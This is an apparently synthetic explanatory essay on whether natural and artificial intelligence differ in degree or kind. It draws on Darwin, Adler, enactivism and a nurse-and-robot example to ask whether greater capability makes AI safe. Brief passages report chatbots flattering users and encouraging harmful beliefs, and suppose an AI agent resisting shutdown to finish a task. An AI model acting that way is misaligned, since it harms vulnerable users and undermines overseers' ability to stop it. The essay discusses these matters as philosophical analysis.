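# Is the gap between natural and artificial intelligence one of degree or of kind, and can capability gains make AI safe?

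## What is the gap, and when is a difference one of kind?

Natural intelligence is the capacity of living things to perceive, learn and solve problems. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to reproduce parts of that capacity in machines. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about how the two relate. Some hold that machines have less of something people have, and that engineering will supply the rest. Others hold that living creatures, because they can be hurt and can die, have something that no present machine has in any amount. This disagreement matters for safety because it affects whether we should expect AI systems to become trustworthy as they become more capable.

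A nurse and a care robot share the night medicine round on a hospital ward, and each works out doses from the charts and gives them to patients. The robot may not know the right dose, which is a gap in competence. It may know the dose but fail to give it every night, for example when someone has moved the bed or the pharmacy has changed its labels, which is a gap in reliability. It may give the right dose every night without caring whether the patient comes to harm, which is a gap in motive. If a fatal dose is given through negligence, a board can take away the nurse's licence but has no such penalty for the robot. This is a gap in accountability, which requires whoever acts to answer for the act and possibly lose by it. A robot could close any one of these gaps and leave the others open.

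Capability, reliability, safety and alignment are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Capability is what a system can do at its best, and researchers usually measure it by success on tasks. Reliability is doing the task equally well every time, even when conditions change, with failures that are predictable and limited. Suppose the ward robot gives 40 doses a night and gets 999 in every 1,000 right. That is an excellent score, but it still means about 15 wrong doses a year, and we can't tell from the score whether those are late vitamin tablets or tenfold overdoses of insulin. A system is safe if it doesn't cause serious harm, whether through error or by pursuing unintended goals. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend and value. A robot that aims to empty its tray by six o'clock, rather than to treat the patients, is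 misaligned even if its doses are right on most nights.

The nurse also has a body. Embodiment means being a physical part of the world one acts in, with sensors, limbs and a controller that the world can damage, so the robot is embodied too. The nurse's body also keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within the range it needs to go on working, which physiologists call homeostasis, and she dies if this fails. Stakes are what an agent itself stands to lose or gain by the outcome of its actions. Some of the nurse's stakes are built in, because they come from her body's need to stay within that range, while other people supply others, such as her licence and her wages. Engineers can also penalise a robot's errors, for instance in training, though it is disputable whether the robot itself loses anything.

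### Darwin's claim and the reply to it

The argument over degree and kind is older than computers, and for most of its history was about animals. Charles Darwin, in *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, a chapter of *The Descent of Man* (1871), held that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is great but "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He extended this even to conscience, arguing that any animal with well-marked social instincts would inevitably acquire a moral sense once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one. The instincts make the animal take pleasure in its fellows and feel some sympathy for them. If it can also remember its past actions, it will feel dissatisfied when it recalls that a passing urge such as hunger overcame the social instinct, which is always present. Language then adds the pressure of public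 opinion, and habit strengthens the result. Because intellect on this account develops a concern the animal already has, Darwin gave no reason to expect a conscience in a creature that has the intellect without the instincts.

In the best-known modern reply, *Darwin's mistake*, the psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued that biological continuity masks a deep break between human and animal minds. Many animals learn about relations they can perceive, but according to the paper, only humans reason systematically about relations between relations. A small child does this when she sees that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

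Much of Penn and colleagues' case concerns how animals pass tests. In one common task, an animal that sees a pair such as AA must choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF must choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of this task. Penn and colleagues point out that animals could pass without grasping sameness, by estimating how much variety a display contains and picking the display with a similar amount. They cite a 2001 experiment that distinguishes the two methods. Two baboons and two people learned the task with arrays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people's performance barely changed. The baboons fell to chance on the "different" trials but did as well as before on the "same" trials. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains this pattern. Identical icons have zero entropy however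 many there are, whereas 16 different icons have four bits and two different icons have one bit, which is much harder to distinguish from zero.

Machines, like baboons, can pass a test using a method that fails when the test changes slightly. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) similarly warns that matching people on coding or translation benchmarks is direct evidence only of specialised competence under well-defined conditions.

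The paper drew mostly vigorous opposition, according to a blog post by the biologist Bownds (2008), *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, with several commentators citing flexible relational abilities in dolphins and birds. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributed the apparent break to the extinction of all the closely related hominids, which means nobody can observe the minds that once lay in between. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might reason better about relations if experimenters gave them the experiences that prepare children to do so. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, found the evidence about animals convincing but asked whether external symbol systems, rather than anything in the human mind on its own, produce the difference. Penn and colleagues wrote of a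 discontinuity in the *degree* to which humans and animals approximate a symbol-manipulating system, and granted that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps. If the leading critics of "degree" need the word to state their own thesis, the distinction between degree and kind is too coarse.

### Adler's distinctions

The philosopher Mortimer Adler had already proposed finer terms in *The Question About Man*, the first chapter of his book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967, reprinted 2011). He divided differences in kind into apparent and real ones, and the real ones into superficial and radical. The definitions below follow Economos's summary in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), a paper for the RAND Corporation.

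| Difference | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In degree | Both things have a property, and one has more of it | Two runways of unequal length |
| Apparent difference in kind | The difference in degree is large and no cases in between are available | Humans and apes, if extinction removed the intermediates |
| Superficial difference in kind | One thing has a property that the other lacks, and a threshold in some underlying quantity explains why | Ice, water and vapour |
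| Radical difference in kind | One thing has a property that the other lacks, and no such threshold is enough to explain it | Human conceptual thought, in Adler's opinion |

Arguments about AI rely mostly on the superficial case. Suppose x is above a critical value c of some graded quantity P, y is below it, and this is enough to explain why x has a further property Q that y lacks. Then x and y really do differ in kind with respect to Q, but a difference of degree produces that difference in kind. For example, one can walk on ice but not on steam because their molecules move at different speeds. In the lecture *Man and brute, part 1* (1966), Adler attributed this position to most of the evolutionists who came after Darwin. They held that only humans have language in the full sense, and they traced it to a threshold in the size and complexity of the brain.

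Adler himself argued on metaphysical grounds that the human difference is radical. He reasoned that concepts are universal and everything material is particular, so no material organ can contain a concept. Economos answered that a speaker utters particular sounds that stand for general words, and that a brain could likewise think with particular states that stand for universals. Adler acknowledged that his position was open to challenge. In a later book, *Intellect* (2020 reprint), he hesitated to name any other radical difference in nature, because someone would probably find a difference of degree underneath it.

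In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (a 1967 lecture, reprinted in 2007), Adler accepted that his view could be refuted by Alan Turing's conversation test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the interrogator could not tell, that would prove that matter can think conceptually, and humans would then differ from the rest of nature only superficially in kind. Adler expected the question to be settled within 50 to 150 years. Language models now converse at length, in ordinary language, on whatever subject an interrogator picks. By Adler's own rule, that counts heavily against the radical reading, at least for the kind of thought that conversation shows.

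Economos's more general complaint was that "kind" is a weaker notion than it sounds. A man with one arm differs in kind from a man with two. Every physical object differs radically from every other, because each has a position in space and time that nothing else can share. The definitions are useful only once someone specifies the property at issue. Whether natural and artificial intelligence differ in kind has no answer as a general question, but it does have one for each of the four gaps on the ward.

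### The four gaps under Adler's test

Knowing the right dose is a matter of degree, because the nurse and the robot both get doses right but one does so more often than the other. The robot may be the more accurate of the two.

Reliability also comes in degrees, because it consists of how often a system fails, how widely the failures vary and how bad they are. Yet a difference in reliability can look like a difference in kind. In *Embodied Natural Intelligence VS Embodied AI*, a talk at the Foresight Institute, Ziyaee, Levin and Bongard ask why such a large gap in capability and reliability persists between natural and artificial systems when they handle the physical world. If no existing machine falls between the clumsy robot and the deft nurse, the difference in kind is what Adler would call apparent, and the next machine may fill the space. A threshold can also create a difference in kind.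 A hospital will leave a robot alone with patients only when its rate of serious error drops below some limit. Above that limit the robot is a supervised tool, and below it the robot is something like a colleague. This difference in kind is real but superficial, because it rests on a difference in error rate that may be very small.

Motive is harder, because "minding" can mean two things. It can mean having the patient's welfare as a goal. Engineers can give a robot such a goal, and the robot can pursue it more or less consistently, so here again the difference is one of degree. But minding can also mean that the patient's harm is bad *for the one who minds*, as when a nurse lies awake over it. If present robots don't mind at all in this second sense, the difference meets Adler's definition of a real difference in kind. Some would go further and say that the word does not apply to a robot,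 much as temperature does not apply to a single molecule. Economos used the molecule example to ask whether differences in kind depend on the model one adopts.

Nothing so far makes this difference radical. Adler conceded that neurology can explain sensation and perception without anything immaterial, and that humans share fear, anger and desire with other animals. He ranked feeling low and conceptual conversation highest. AI systems can now hold such conversations without, as far as anyone has shown, having feelings first, so the path from machine to human need not go through the same stages as the path from animal to human. A body that can die would not by itself give a machine a stake in anyone else's survival. When a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, her own blood sugar doesn't change. Her stake in the patient's survival has to come from something like Darwin's social instincts, which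 a machine built only to preserve itself would lack.

Accountability is the clearest difference in kind, since the nurse holds a licence and the robot does not. The law does not license robots however well they score, so no threshold explains the difference, and by the letter of Adler's definitions it is radical. Yet a legislature could abolish it by changing the law, which is a flaw in Adler's scheme because its terms suit natural properties better than legal ones.

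A licence for robots would change little if losing it did not matter to the robot. Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, argues that people can punish only an agent that exists as an individual in physical space and has an interest of its own in what happens there. If he is right, a robot cannot itself be held accountable until the motive gap closes, although the hospital and the manufacturer can lose money and reputation in the meantime. Adler thought that moral responsibility requires free will, and that free will requires an immaterial cause, so a machine that passed Turing's test would undermine the responsibility of nurses as well as robots. Dumouchel's condition is more useful on a ward, because the threat of losing a licence can make a nurse careful whether or not free will exists. Dumouchel also thinks the differences he describes result from how people have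 chosen to build these systems, and he leaves open whether later systems will come closer to the human form, so a difference in kind may be temporary.

### Whether intelligence has a scale

Talk of degree assumes something that both parties have more or less of. For correct doses this is no trouble, but for intelligence as a whole it is contentious. The best-known attempt at a general scale belongs to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who later worked at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, noted that human intelligence tests suit neither a monkey nor a new learning algorithm. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then offered one measure for arbitrary machines, with intelligence defined as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the notation of Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025),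 in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, lightly simplified, the formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and w is the environment's weight in the total. The sum runs over every environment in the set.

The weights can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, a pharmacology quiz and the ward at night. The robot scores 0.95 on the quiz and 0.40 on the ward, while the nurse scores 0.80 and 0.85. The robot wins by 0.895 to 0.805 if the quiz carries nine tenths of the weight, but the nurse wins by 0.825 to 0.675 if the two count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*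 (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal, and without it there is no agreed basis for ranking the nurse and the robot.

Even with agreed weights, the formula measures little besides capability. Because it is a weighted average, it can miss differences in reliability, giving the same score to an agent that does tolerably everywhere and to one that does brilliantly in most environments but disastrously in a few. The formula also takes the reward as given by the environment, so a high score shows that an agent is good at reaching the goals set for it, but not which goals it would pursue on a real ward.

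Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University, denies that a scale of intelligence would measure anything. In an interview by Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". People apply it to thoughts and actions they judge to be done well, and someone who thinks unintelligently is still thinking. The standards depend on context. A person may be poor at logic but very shrewd about other people, and restricting the word to what IQ tests measure is a stipulation. On his view, then, no single scale ranks people, machines and animals, from a bacterium up to a distinguished philosopher. Crane concludes that "superintelligence", meaning machine intelligence far above the human level, has no clear content.

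The argument works against a general scale of intelligence but is weaker against scales for particular abilities. Crane accepts that it is a real question what human cognitive capacities are, and capacities can be compared one at a time even if "intelligent" is only a term of praise. Dumouchel similarly concludes that comparisons between people and machines are always local and partial. How local they are is an empirical question. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), there is sufficient evidence that humans and AI systems tend to fail on the same items, provided researchers find a good proxy for difficulty, and this would allow both to be measured on the same scale for a given ability. However, scales made for humans can mislead when carelessly applied to AI. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that a rise from 50 to 55 on an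 IQ test might be a large advance for an AI system, although it looks trivial on a scale fitted to the human population.

Intelligence can also differ by degree along many dimensions instead of one. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adopts the biologist Michael Levin's idea of intelligence as a space with many dimensions, including memory, time horizon and embodiment, in which a bacterium, a crow and a language model occupy different regions. The nurse then indisputably outranks the robot only if she is at least as good on every dimension. Otherwise, the order depends on the weights, as it did in the two-environment example.

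These commitments affect how researchers interpret the same event. Oldenburg and colleagues call those who believe in one universal capacity realists and those who believe in many incommensurable ones pluralists. When a care robot drops a cup, a realist tends to see an engineering problem that more data will fix, and a pluralist tends to see a fundamental mismatch. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out that pluralism makes the word "intelligence" meaningless if it counts every strategy that works in its own niche as intelligence. For the nurse and the robot, it is safest to drop the word and compare them gap by gap.

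### What a difference in kind does not settle

A difference in kind may not affect performance. An aeroplane does not flap, feed or heal, but it flies faster and carries more than any bird can. Dumouchel mentions aeroplanes to make the related point that people build machines to do what they cannot do unaided, so it should surprise no one when a machine beats them at some task. Similarly, a robot could give medicine more accurately than a nurse without caring about anyone. The difference affects performance only if the task depends on what the machine lacks. Flight turned out not to require feathers. Yet a sparrow can land on a thin branch in a gusting wind and an airliner cannot, so the disadvantage of leaving something out may appear only in conditions the designers did not consider.

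A difference of degree may never close. Suppose a robot's serious errors per thousand doses fall over successive versions from 8 to 6, then to 5, then to 4.5, with each improvement half the size of the one before. If that pattern continues, the rate will never fall below 4. If the hospital's limit is 1, the gap is one of degree, but it is permanent. We have to measure real systems to learn whether they level off like this or keep improving past the limit, because calling the gap one of degree doesn't settle that.

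### Three positions

Three positions on AI safety differ on which of the four gaps endanger the patient and what would close them. On the capability view, reliability and safety are skills, or products of skill, and so improve with scale and training. Its defenders can accept that a robot differs in kind from a nurse when it comes to minding. They think this difference matters no more to safety than an aeroplane's lack of feathers matters to flight, because the right dose at the right time protects the patient.

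The stakes view holds that reliability and safety depend on having something at stake, which present AI systems lack and capability gains do not provide. Some defenders argue from self-maintenance, claiming that things matter to a creature only because it must keep itself alive. The view does not require a radical difference in kind. Someone can hold it and also believe that engineers could build a machine with something to lose, or that outside institutions could make up for the lack.

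A third position, unlike the other two, separates capability from goals. It holds that greater capability closes the competence gap, and perhaps much of the reliability gap, but doesn't determine a system's goals. Its proponents usually cite the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Legg and Hutter's formula is consistent with this thesis, since an agent can score well on it whatever it is asked to achieve.

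The three views give different answers about whether patients would be safer if the robot became ten times better at pharmacology. On the capability view, they would be safer. On the stakes view, they would be safer in situations that the robot's training covered, but about as exposed as before in situations nobody foresaw. On the third view, it depends on what the robot is trying to do, and if its aim is wrong, the added skill makes it more dangerous.

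## Does intelligence depend on having something to lose?

The stakes view predicts that greater skill will do little for patients in situations nobody foresaw. The philosophical argument behind this prediction starts from living things and has four steps:

1. To act well in an open world, a system must tell what matters from what does not.
2. Things matter only to a being that can fail to continue.
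3. Present AI systems do not keep themselves going by their own activity.
4. So nothing matters to these systems, and whatever judgement they show comes from people.

An open world is one where nobody can list in advance everything that may turn out to matter. Philosophers and biologists developed the steps of the argument separately, and several of them accept only part of it. If the whole argument is right, natural and artificial intelligence differ in kind, and the difference affects how well machines perform.

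### Telling what matters from what does not

The frame problem started as a technical puzzle in early AI, and philosophers broadened it into the question of how any agent copes with a practically endless context. Suppose a nurse walks into a patient's room. The radiator is hissing, somebody has moved the chair, the drip has a new label and the patient's lips are slightly blue. She goes straight to the patient. A program that had to work through every fact in the room, and every consequence of each fact, would still be working hours later.

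*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) estimates that a chess game can follow roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, since a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer, with 10,000 words to choose from at each place, has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Chess programs win without examining every sequence, because they score positions a few moves ahead and discard poor sequences. But the rules of chess fix in advance what can happen and what counts as winning.

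Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, call a setting like this a small world. Organisms live in a large one, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and few problems come already defined. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to work out what kind of problem it faces. Rules of thumb don't remove this need. The nurse can apply the rule "check the airway first" only after she has recognised an emergency. Jaeger and colleagues also argue that a program can't find what is relevant by searching for the best answer, because the search needs limits, and choosing those limits requires another search with limits of its own, without end.

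Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI for decades, had a similar complaint about programs that ran on explicit facts and rules. He thought that a fact about which facts are relevant is just one more meaningless fact (Froese and Ziemke, 2009, *Enactive artificial intelligence*). The record of such programs supports him. Cyc, a project to record common sense in a form computers can use, had 25 million entries after 40 years, but the computer scientist Peter Denning says they still did not give expert systems enough background to be experts (SciTechDaily).

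Dreyfus himself thought that people notice what is significant *for them*, given their bodies and motives. A machine would therefore need a detailed model of a body like ours, which he saw no chance of anyone building. Froese and Ziemke agreed that building such a model would be difficult, but they didn't think it was necessary. If researchers could find out what makes anything significant for any creature, they could start with something much simpler than a person.

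Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that a system must pick out what matters, but people disagree about whether it can do so without having something to lose.

### What a bacterium has that a thermostat lacks

For the philosopher Hans Jonas, metabolism was the simplest case of significance. In passages that Froese and Ziemke quote, he discusses a torpedo that senses its target and steers towards it. An observer can say that the torpedo has a goal, but Jonas argued that a purpose of its own would also require something between sensing and moving that is concerned with the result. A machine exists whether it is running or at rest, whereas an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Because the organism can cease to exist, it has an interest in continuing.

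According to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, an organism has to keep producing itself. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. A living cell's network of chemical processes makes the enzymes, membranes and other parts that keep the network running. A car factory, by contrast, is allopoietic because it makes something other than itself.

Self-production alone doesn't explain why one situation is better for a cell than another, because a network that runs until it breaks is either running or not. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity as a further condition. Thompson (2011) explains that an adaptive system monitors its own self-production and regulates it according to whether conditions are improving or deteriorating. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that this requires a regulatory subsystem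 partly decoupled from the basic metabolism it serves. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such additions as extensions of Maturana and Varela's theory, and perhaps departures from it. The resulting approach is usually called enactivism, and it holds that a creature brings meaning into its world through its own activity.

Enactivists also call organisms precarious, meaning that their self-production can fail at any time. Precariousness alone is not enough for anything to matter, because a candle flame is precarious too. *Pregnant Agencies* notes that everything far from equilibrium tends to decay, but only living systems act to counter the decay. A flame does nothing to find more wax. More carefully stated, then, the enactivist claim is that things matter to a being that produces itself, can fail at it, and acts on signs that it is failing.

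A bacterium swimming in a dish with more sugar on one side senses whether the concentration is rising or falling. If it is rising, the bacterium keeps going, and if it is falling, it changes direction, so after enough turns it ends up among the sugar. It uses the sugar to rebuild its membrane, its enzymes and the sensors that led it there. If it goes without sugar for too long, those parts break down and it dies. Thompson says that it swims up the gradient because sugar is food for it and more is better than less. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami add in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory* that attractiveness is not a chemical property of glucose. The same molecule would not attract a creature that couldn't use it.

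A householder sets a thermostat to 20 degrees in a room that is at 18, and the thermostat keeps the heating on until the room reaches 20. Like the bacterium, it senses a difference and responds with an action that usually reduces it. But if the boiler fails and the room drops to 5 degrees, the thermostat is unharmed. It would also be no better or worse off if the householder had set it to 12.

A user staying in a stranger's house asks the chatbot where the sugar is likely to be. It suggests the cupboard nearest the kettle and leaves out irrelevant details such as the age of the house and the colour of the curtains. A wrong answer would leave the user without sugar, but it would not change the chatbot's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. Of the three, the chatbot is by far the best at working out what is relevant to a question, although it has no more to lose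 than the thermostat.

An engineer might try to fix this by giving a machine needs. By 2009 many roboticists thought they had dealt with the problem of meaning by connecting a controller to the world through sensors and motors. Froese and Ziemke accepted that this had made robots more robust and flexible, but denied that it gave a robot any perspective of its own. They discuss a robot with two inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs change what the robot does, but "thirst" is the designer's word for one of them, and the robot would behave the same if they were called A and B. The signals inside a bacterium could be renamed too, so the labels can't be the whole difference. The difference is that a starving bacterium falls apart, whereas the robot's "thirst" can reach its maximum without anything drying out. A machine whose own working depended on the variable would be harder to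 distinguish from a bacterium in this way.

A bacterium can have something to lose without feeling anything. *Could all life be sentient* (2025) distinguishes sentience, the ability to feel, from what physiologists call irritability, the ability to receive and respond to a stimulus. Heylighen argues that language models have no feelings, because to feel is to experience a situation as good or bad for one's own life, and a model has no life that a prompt could disturb. Froese and Ziemke more cautiously grant that precarious metabolism does not explain why it feels like anything to be a creature. The four-step argument does not depend on explaining this, because it concerns whether anything is good or bad for a system and whether the system can tell what matters, either of which could be true of something that has no experience.

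### Values as stand-ins for natural selection

Heylighen tries to bridge the wide gap between a response to sugar in a dish and a nurse's concern for a patient with the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of the vicarious selector. This is an inner substitute for natural selection. For example, a bitter berry may be poisonous. Natural selection could eliminate animals that eat such berries, but an animal that dislikes bitterness spits the berry out and lives, so its dislike acts as a vicarious selector. On this account, values are systematic preferences, and an organism's basic values are the preferences that such selectors produce.

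Selectors can be wrong, as when a preference for sweetness leads an animal to eat poisonous fruit. But animals whose selectors systematically mislead them leave fewer descendants, and evolution has added new selectors that correct the old ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and the ability to imagine that pain lets it avoid the bush altogether. In people, beliefs, reasoning and social norms supplement these older mechanisms. Heylighen stresses that nothing combines all of these into a single score. Many partly independent selectors favour different actions, and the result depends on circumstances, so somebody on a diet may eat freely when very hungry.

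Heylighen then applies the same idea to AI. He considers reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens successful responses and weakens unsuccessful ones, to be a form of vicarious selection too, so language models do have selectors of a kind. But people select models for usefulness, so the selectors track users' approval instead of the model's own survival. Heylighen says that models have acquired preferences rather than inherent values. A system trained to please its users will tend to agree with them. Chatbots, unlike friends, don't lose anyone when a user comes to harm, and he cites cases in which they encouraged people with unhealthy beliefs, some of whom became psychotic or took their own lives.

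That example shows how borrowed values can go wrong, but it doesn't show that having nothing to lose was the cause. People with plenty to lose also flatter others. Developers might reduce the problem by rewarding the model for disagreeing when it should, without giving it anything to lose.

### Whether present machines keep themselves going

A data centre takes in electricity and gives off heat, somewhat as an organism takes in food and gives off waste. Heylighen replies that staff and equipment maintain this flow and that it plays no part in the model's decisions. If the power failed, the model would stop, and it has no drive to restore the supply. He considers a robot's body little different, since apart from its sensors it is mostly hard, inert material and needs only a charged battery.

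Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, goes further and denies that robots are embodied. He uses "embodiment" more narrowly than roboticists do, to mean a history of relations with an environment, shaped by natural selection. Adding sensors and motors to a program does not give it that history. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* argues that an organism's surroundings matter to it because it depends on them. A fully autonomous machine with general abilities would need the same dependence, which its makers would have to re-create. That may not be feasible, and if it is, the result may be neither controllable nor advantageous.

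The worry about control follows from Bruiger's view of autonomy, in which a mere tool carries its programmers' values but a truly autonomous machine would have its own. People could pass their values on to such a machine only in the limited ways that adults influence children, so designers would have to give up some control for every gain in autonomy. If so, the hospital could have a robot that obeys or one that cares what happens, but it could not count on getting both in one machine. Bruiger may overstate this, because nurses are as autonomous as anyone and mostly follow the medication chart. But nurses already share a great deal with their employers, including a need for food, a fear of pain and a childhood among other people, and an artificial organism might share none of it.

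Jonas's contrast between machines and organisms is less clean than he made it. Laboratories keep bacteria in freezers for years and then revive them, so a bacterium, like a machine, can exist at rest. His defenders can answer that an active bacterium uses up its own parts and must replace them, while answering questions leaves a chatbot's weights unchanged. Chips do wear out, but technicians replace them, and the same model runs on the new ones. An AI agent might try to avoid a shutdown that would stop it finishing a task, but it would do so to serve a goal that somebody gave it, whereas a bacterium's goals depend on its staying alive. The claim that AI systems do not keep themselves going therefore holds for present systems, but it does not rule out building ones that do.

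### People care about more than staying alive

One objection to the claim that things matter only to beings that can stop existing is that people care about more than their own survival. A hunger striker cares about something more than food, and a dying man rewrites his will although he won't be there when anyone reads it. If things mattered to people only as a means of staying alive, both would be making some kind of mistake.

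Evolution explains part of this. Heylighen notes that natural selection favours creatures that protect their offspring as well as themselves, so a parent who runs into a burning house is acting on an evolved value. The dying man may be too, if he is leaving his money to his grandchildren. The explanation is weaker for the hunger striker, who may be starving on behalf of strangers or for a principle.

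Enactivists reply more generally that norms exist on several levels. *Levels and Norm-Development* distinguishes vital norms, which concern staying alive, from norms of movement, norms between bodies and norms of language. A violinist who plays out of tune breaks a norm without endangering her life. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss the proposal that stable patterns of sensing and moving can sustain themselves and thereby ground values. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* applies the framework to bad habits and addiction, in which a self-sustaining pattern may damage the person's body.

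The reply saves the claim but weakens it. If a pattern of movement can ground a norm because the pattern might break down, then a norm requires some organisation to be at risk, but not necessarily a life. A machine without a metabolism might have such an organisation, and Kiverstein and colleagues discuss the proposal as a way to design artificial agents. The weakened claim explains how things first came to matter on Earth, but it doesn't rule out things mattering to machines.

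The word "only" is also a problem. The gods in Homer cannot die, yet they quarrel over Troy, grieve for their mortal children and resent insults. Readers follow this easily, because a being that cannot die can still lose a son or a reputation. Jonas's defenders can say that Homer gave his gods the concerns of mortals and that a real immortal would have none. That may be true, but it needs an argument. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge in a footnote that their claim about metabolism and meaning does not follow by logical necessity, and suggest judging it by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

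The remaining evidence comes from nature, where every creature that cares about anything can die. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all known life shares a common ancestry. As a result, every creature that cares is mortal, made of cells and a product of evolution, and we can't tell from observing animals which of these three traits caring depends on.

### Why the origin of a disposition should matter

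Functionalists hold that something is a mind because of its organisation, not its material. On their view, a state counts as concern for a patient if it does what concern does, such as directing attention to the patient and changing plans when she gets worse. They ask why it should matter whether natural selection or an engineer produced that state.

Suppose that chemists assemble an exact copy of the bacterium. The copy has no ancestors and no history of natural selection, but it still swims up the gradient and falls apart without sugar. If sugar matters to the original, it presumably matters to the copy too. So a history of natural selection can't be what makes sugar matter, which is a problem for Bruiger, who includes that history in his definition of embodiment. It would also be a problem for Heylighen if he meant that values are inherent because evolution produced them. But he also describes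 inherent values as those that serve a drive to keep a body going, and the copy has that drive from the start.

Jonas and Di Paolo avoid this objection because they ask what a system is doing now. Froese and Ziemke treat metabolism as one physical example of a more general kind of organisation, which brings them close to functionalism. The dispute is then about which organisation counts. A functionalist can accept a system with the right dispositions towards patients, while an enactivist also requires that the system's own failures can destroy it.

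If two robots on the ward acted alike in every possible situation, patients would be equally safe with either, even if only one of the robots maintained itself precariously. An enactivist would say that only that robot has a perspective of its own. Anyone who wants to use this argument in a debate about safety therefore has to defend the stronger claim that a system with nothing to lose will sooner or later act differently from one that has something to lose.

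### Levin's continuum

Enactivists believe that life and mind are continuous, but many of them draw a sharp line around life. Jaeger and colleagues describe a discrete discontinuity between living and non-living things, and say that only organisms are true agents. The biologist Levin, in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, rejects any such line, since every person was once a single cell and cognition comes in degrees across very different bodies. He asks why only evolution should ever be able to produce systems with preferences and goals. He also asks about cyborgs, which combine human brains with technology in various proportions, and anyone who thinks that living things have something machines lack should be able to say at which proportion it disappears.

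Levin thinks we can no longer decide how to treat a system by asking what it is made of or where it came from. Words like "machine" and "mind" describe ways of dealing with a system, and several may suit the same system for different purposes. He arranges systems along a spectrum, from those we can only rewire to those we can reason with, and says we have to find out by experiment where a given system belongs.

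Part of Levin's argument does not address Jonas and the enactivists, because it concerns materials and origins, while they care about how a system is organised. A gradual path does not rule out a difference in kind, because a threshold along the path could produce what Adler called a superficial difference in kind. Levin also attributes much of the resistance to his view to fear and insecurity. He may be right about some people, but their motives do not affect whether Jonas's argument works.

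His demand for experiments is harder to meet, because it is unclear what observation would show that sugar matters to a bacterium rather than merely attracts it. *Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI* (2020) starts from the premise that all organisms have cognition and agency, much as enactivists do, but treats cognition as information processing, even in bacteria. As long as the enactivist and information-processing descriptions both fit the bacterium's behavior, the sharp line between living and nonliving things is an interpretation that someone could reject while accepting all the facts.

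However, the continuum does not justify leaving a chatbot in charge of patients. Levin calls current AI "meager" and thinks it is too early to say where any particular system falls on the continuum.

### Borrowed judgement

The argument's best-known slogan comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He argued that to understand a story about guilt or self-respect, a reader must care about who he or she is. This stake differs from Jonas's, because a person can lose self-respect and remain healthy.

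Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed the remark in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He separated reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which requires a commitment to the world itself and responsibility for getting it right. Suppose a chart gives a patient's weight as 7 kilograms, but the patient is a grown man. Reckoning produces the correct dose for 7 kilograms. Someone with judgement expects the chart to match the patient, notices that it doesn't, and weighs him.

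Language models now do well at answering questions about guilt and self-respect in stories, which allows a test of both ideas that was unavailable in 1979. Their performance is strong evidence against Haugeland if he meant that nothing could perform like a reader without caring. It doesn't refute him if he meant that performance without caring isn't real understanding, but then his claim can no longer be used to predict how well a machine will do.

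Heylighen explains how models manage this. People write about what matters to them and mostly leave out what doesn't, so their texts already contain a selection. A model that learns to continue such texts learns the selection too. Its attention mechanism gives more weight to the earlier words that bear on what comes next, so the model never has to go through the 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Values come along with relevance. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model is likely to continue with "morally wrong" and practically certain not to continue with "a type of motor sport". (Heylighen also uses this against the orthogonality thesis.)

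The models' success exposes a gap in the four-step argument. The first step says that a system has to tell what matters, which can mean what matters to somebody else. The second step is about what matters *to the system*. These are different, since a vet can tell that a horse has a sore foot and needs rest without needing rest herself. To get from the first step to the second, the argument needs another premise, that only a being with stakes of its own can keep track of the stakes of others. The vet fits this premise because she has stakes of her own, but the chatbot is a counterexample, at least for situations that people have often described in writing.

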